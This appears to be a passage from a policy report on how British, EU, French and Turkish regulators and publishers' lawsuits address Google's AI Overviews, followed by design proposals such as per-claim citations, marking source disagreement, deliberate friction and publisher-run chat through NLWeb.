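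Another objection is that the rule binds only Google. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research organisation, warned of a two-tier system in which Google needs publishers' consent while other AI developers answer only to copyright law. The CMA reasons that Google has an advantage its rivals lack, because publishers have to let Google crawl their sites if they want to be found at all. Letting publishers refuse the use of their content in AI removes some of this advantage, but it does little about assistants that do not depend on a search monopoly.

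Two other British measures affect how Google ranks sources and how people choose a search service. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, obliges Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features. The regulator has also proposed a screen for choosing a search service. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*, reports that it would have room for 12 services, including AI assistants, and that users of Chrome on computers and iPhones could not skip it. The CMA was still analysing responses to the proposal when it published them in October. The screen would let people choose which service writes their answers, but not which pages those answers draw on. If many chose an assistant, publishers could even lose visits.

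### The European investigation and other cases

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into how Google uses publishers' material for AI, and has not yet reached a decision. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out in the summer of 2026, with replies due by 28 August. *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (The News International, 2026) says the questionnaire asked whether publishers planned to use the opt-out and what commercial considerations affected their choice. If publishers can't afford to use it, the opt-out would be a weak defence for Google.

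Five French publishers' associations added a complaint in October, with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Fines in the investigation can reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

This investigation is separate from a case the Commission has already decided. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms, that Google ranked its own services, such as flight and hotel search, more favourably than those of competitors. The Commission fined Google €460 million, but the finding does not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

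The table shows where the main regulatory proceedings stand in early December 2026.

| Authority | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Publishers' control over AI use, figures and credit | In force since 3 December, except the page-level control |
| CMA | Fair ranking, including in AI features | Imposed in June |
| CMA | Choice of search service or assistant | Proposed |
| European Commission | Google's use of publishers' material for AI | Under investigation |
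| European Commission | Google's preference for its own services | Decided in July, without covering AI Overviews |
| French competition authority | Payment for AI Overviews | Requested by publishers in August |
| Turkish competition authority | News publishers' right to leave, and terms of use | Interim order of 8 October |

A French press association has asked the competition authority to make Google pay, after a July ruling against Meta, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. Turkey has gone further than Britain on payment. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that the interim order gives news publishers the right to terms based on the value of their material and the right to leave AI Overviews while staying in Search. The order covers only news, so a recipe site or a forum gains nothing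 from it.

Publishers have also sued Google over AI Overviews. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, filed its case in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, filed in September. Both complaints rely mainly on competition law. They allege that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply material for answers that compete with them, because a site that refused would disappear from the results. Google's new setting weakens that argument for the period after August 2026, but not for the two years before. Copyright cases about training raise a different question, because a court could allow a company to train a model on an article and still object to a summary that replaces it.

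### Extending the open internet to AI

Most of these proceedings concern Google's dealings with publishers, but Arcep's *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator, focuses on users. Since 2015, EU law has required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, regardless of its sender or content, to protect people's right to obtain and distribute the content and services of their choice. Arcep argues that generative AI services have become another gateway to the internet, and that this right means little if the internet provider delivers every page but the user sees only a summary of a few pages that an AI system selected.

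Arcep's chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, compares an AI agent to a newsagent who summarises the papers, then offers to book the customer's train and order dinner. The service is convenient, but the customer doesn't know how the newsagent chooses or which companies have contracts with him. La Raudière expects that if the internet closes, it will do so gradually, as people get used to not choosing.

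The report makes six recommendations:

1. European and international rules on AI should reaffirm the open internet principle, and researchers should continue to study how AI affects it.
2. AI services and websites should connect through open protocols, detailed enough to distinguish between training, indexing and use by agents.
3. Publishers and other providers should receive fair value for their material, without conditions that shut out new AI companies.
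4. Regulators should use existing European laws, including the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, to keep AI services open.
5. AI services should become more transparent and easier for outsiders to assess.
6. Users should be able to define and control how they use generative AI.

The second recommendation would improve on robots.txt, which lets a site set rules for a named crawler but has no standard way to permit one use of a page and refuse another. A shared protocol could let a museum allow AI companies to index a page and quote it with a link, but not to train on it. The protocol would still depend on those companies complying.

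Arcep supports trials of very small automatic payments and organisations that manage rights on behalf of many publishers. It also suggests a model from French press law, which requires digital newsstands (apps that sell access to many titles) to accept political and general news publications that ask to join, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A similar rule for AI services could help small newspapers that AI companies would otherwise not approach. It would be harder to apply, because a three-sentence answer has room for very few of the titles that a newsstand can display.

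The same difficulty affects the comparison with internet providers. A provider can treat all pages equally because it only carries them, but an answer engine has to select relevant ones, such as a page on rice storage rather than one on rice pudding for a question about storing rice. Arcep's principle therefore cannot require neutrality in the original sense. It could more plausibly require a service to disclose its commercial partnerships, let users exclude or prefer sources, and connect to services other than its own. Arcep's recommendations have no legal force, and some of them would need new European legislation.

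### Citations for each claim

Some changes to the answer itself require neither payments nor opt-outs. An answer engine could link every factual claim to the passage that supports it. Before the answer appears, a separate program could check each claim against that passage, much as Xu and colleagues did with finished answers, and delete or mark unsupported claims. This would reconnect statements with their sources, but it would take computing time and remove some true statements, such as weather figures that come from a data feed and appear on no cited page.

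The British rule moves a little way in this direction, but it lets Google weigh clear credit against the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the diversity of sources. Google must also publish an explanation of how it measures the factual accuracy of its answers. The CMA declined to require a dedicated procedure for complaints about wrong credit, but Google must tell publishers how to report it, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

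Google has placed more links within the text of its answers, with previews of the sites. It also gives more prominence to sources that users select as preferred, and labels links to publications they subscribe to. These features suit newspapers that already have loyal readers but do little for unknown sites, which depend most on search.

Better links make sources easier to open but don't give people a reason to open them. In He and Liu's experiment, people often hovered over visible sources but rarely opened them. Showing sources beside the text may therefore help readers judge an answer while adding almost nothing to publishers' traffic.

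### Marking disagreement

An answer could also show where its sources disagree. For cooked rice, it might list the American and British storage times side by side, with a link to each agency's page. The reader would learn that the question has no single answer and have a reason to open at least one of the pages.

Such marks would be fairly rare if the system compared only the pages it cites. Xu and colleagues found conflicting sources for 1.4 per cent of claims, or about one such claim in every five or six AI Overviews. An overview that cites only the American agency contains no conflict to mark, so the system would have to search other pages for disagreement. It would also need to distinguish a real dispute from an error on an obscure website. Marking every objection could make a settled question look open. In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured marks made people trust correct statements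 less.

### Deliberate friction

In *Agency Among Agents*, Liu and Almeda (2025) argue for keeping some of the steps between a question and its answer that most designers try to remove. They call their approach "hypertextual friction" and base it on older ideas about linked documents, in which readers choose a path and can see where each piece came from. They compare Wikipedia with Instagram's Explore page, and AI image generators with Are.na, a site where people arrange links and pictures into collections. Wikipedia readers choose which links to follow and can inspect an article's sources and earlier versions, while Instagram's software selects what comes next without showing how.

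Applied to search, this could mean an assistant shows four short descriptions of pages and asks the user which to use before writing an answer. The user would again do some of the selecting and would at least learn the publishers' names. Liu and Almeda argue from existing designs rather than from an experiment, so whether people would learn more or visit more pages remains untested.

Adding friction would slow users down. People in the vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues worked twice as fast with a language model and liked it better, and a company that slowed its assistant down could lose users to one that didn't. Friction would also be hardest on people who read with difficulty or are using a second language. A designer could limit these drawbacks by adding the extra step only where a mistake would be serious or the sources disagree. For example, the assistant would give the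 capital of Peru at once but show the source pages before answering a question about a child's dose of paracetamol.

### Conversation on the publisher's own site

Publishers can also offer chat interfaces on their own sites. NLWeb, an open-source project that Microsoft introduced in May 2025, lets a website answer questions in ordinary language from its own pages. It uses the descriptive labels that many sites already add to their pages for search engines. A visitor to a recipe site could ask for a vegetarian dinner without nuts that takes half an hour, then ask what to use instead of aubergine. The answer is still generated text, but the visitor is on the publisher's site, where she can see its advertisements, subscribe, or open the full recipe.

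This preserves a publisher's relationship with readers who come to its site. It does not bring them there, so it helps a well-known recipe site more than one that people find only through Google. It also limits each answer to one publisher's material, so a visitor to the American food safety site would still not learn about the British limit.

NLWeb sites can answer software as well as people, through the Model Context Protocol. An agent could put the question about dinner to ten recipe sites and combine their replies without its user visiting any of them. Each publisher could charge the agent or refuse it, the same choices it had with crawlers. The publisher would also have to pay to run the model, and a hobbyist who writes about houseplants cannot spread that cost over millions of visitors as a large recipe company can.
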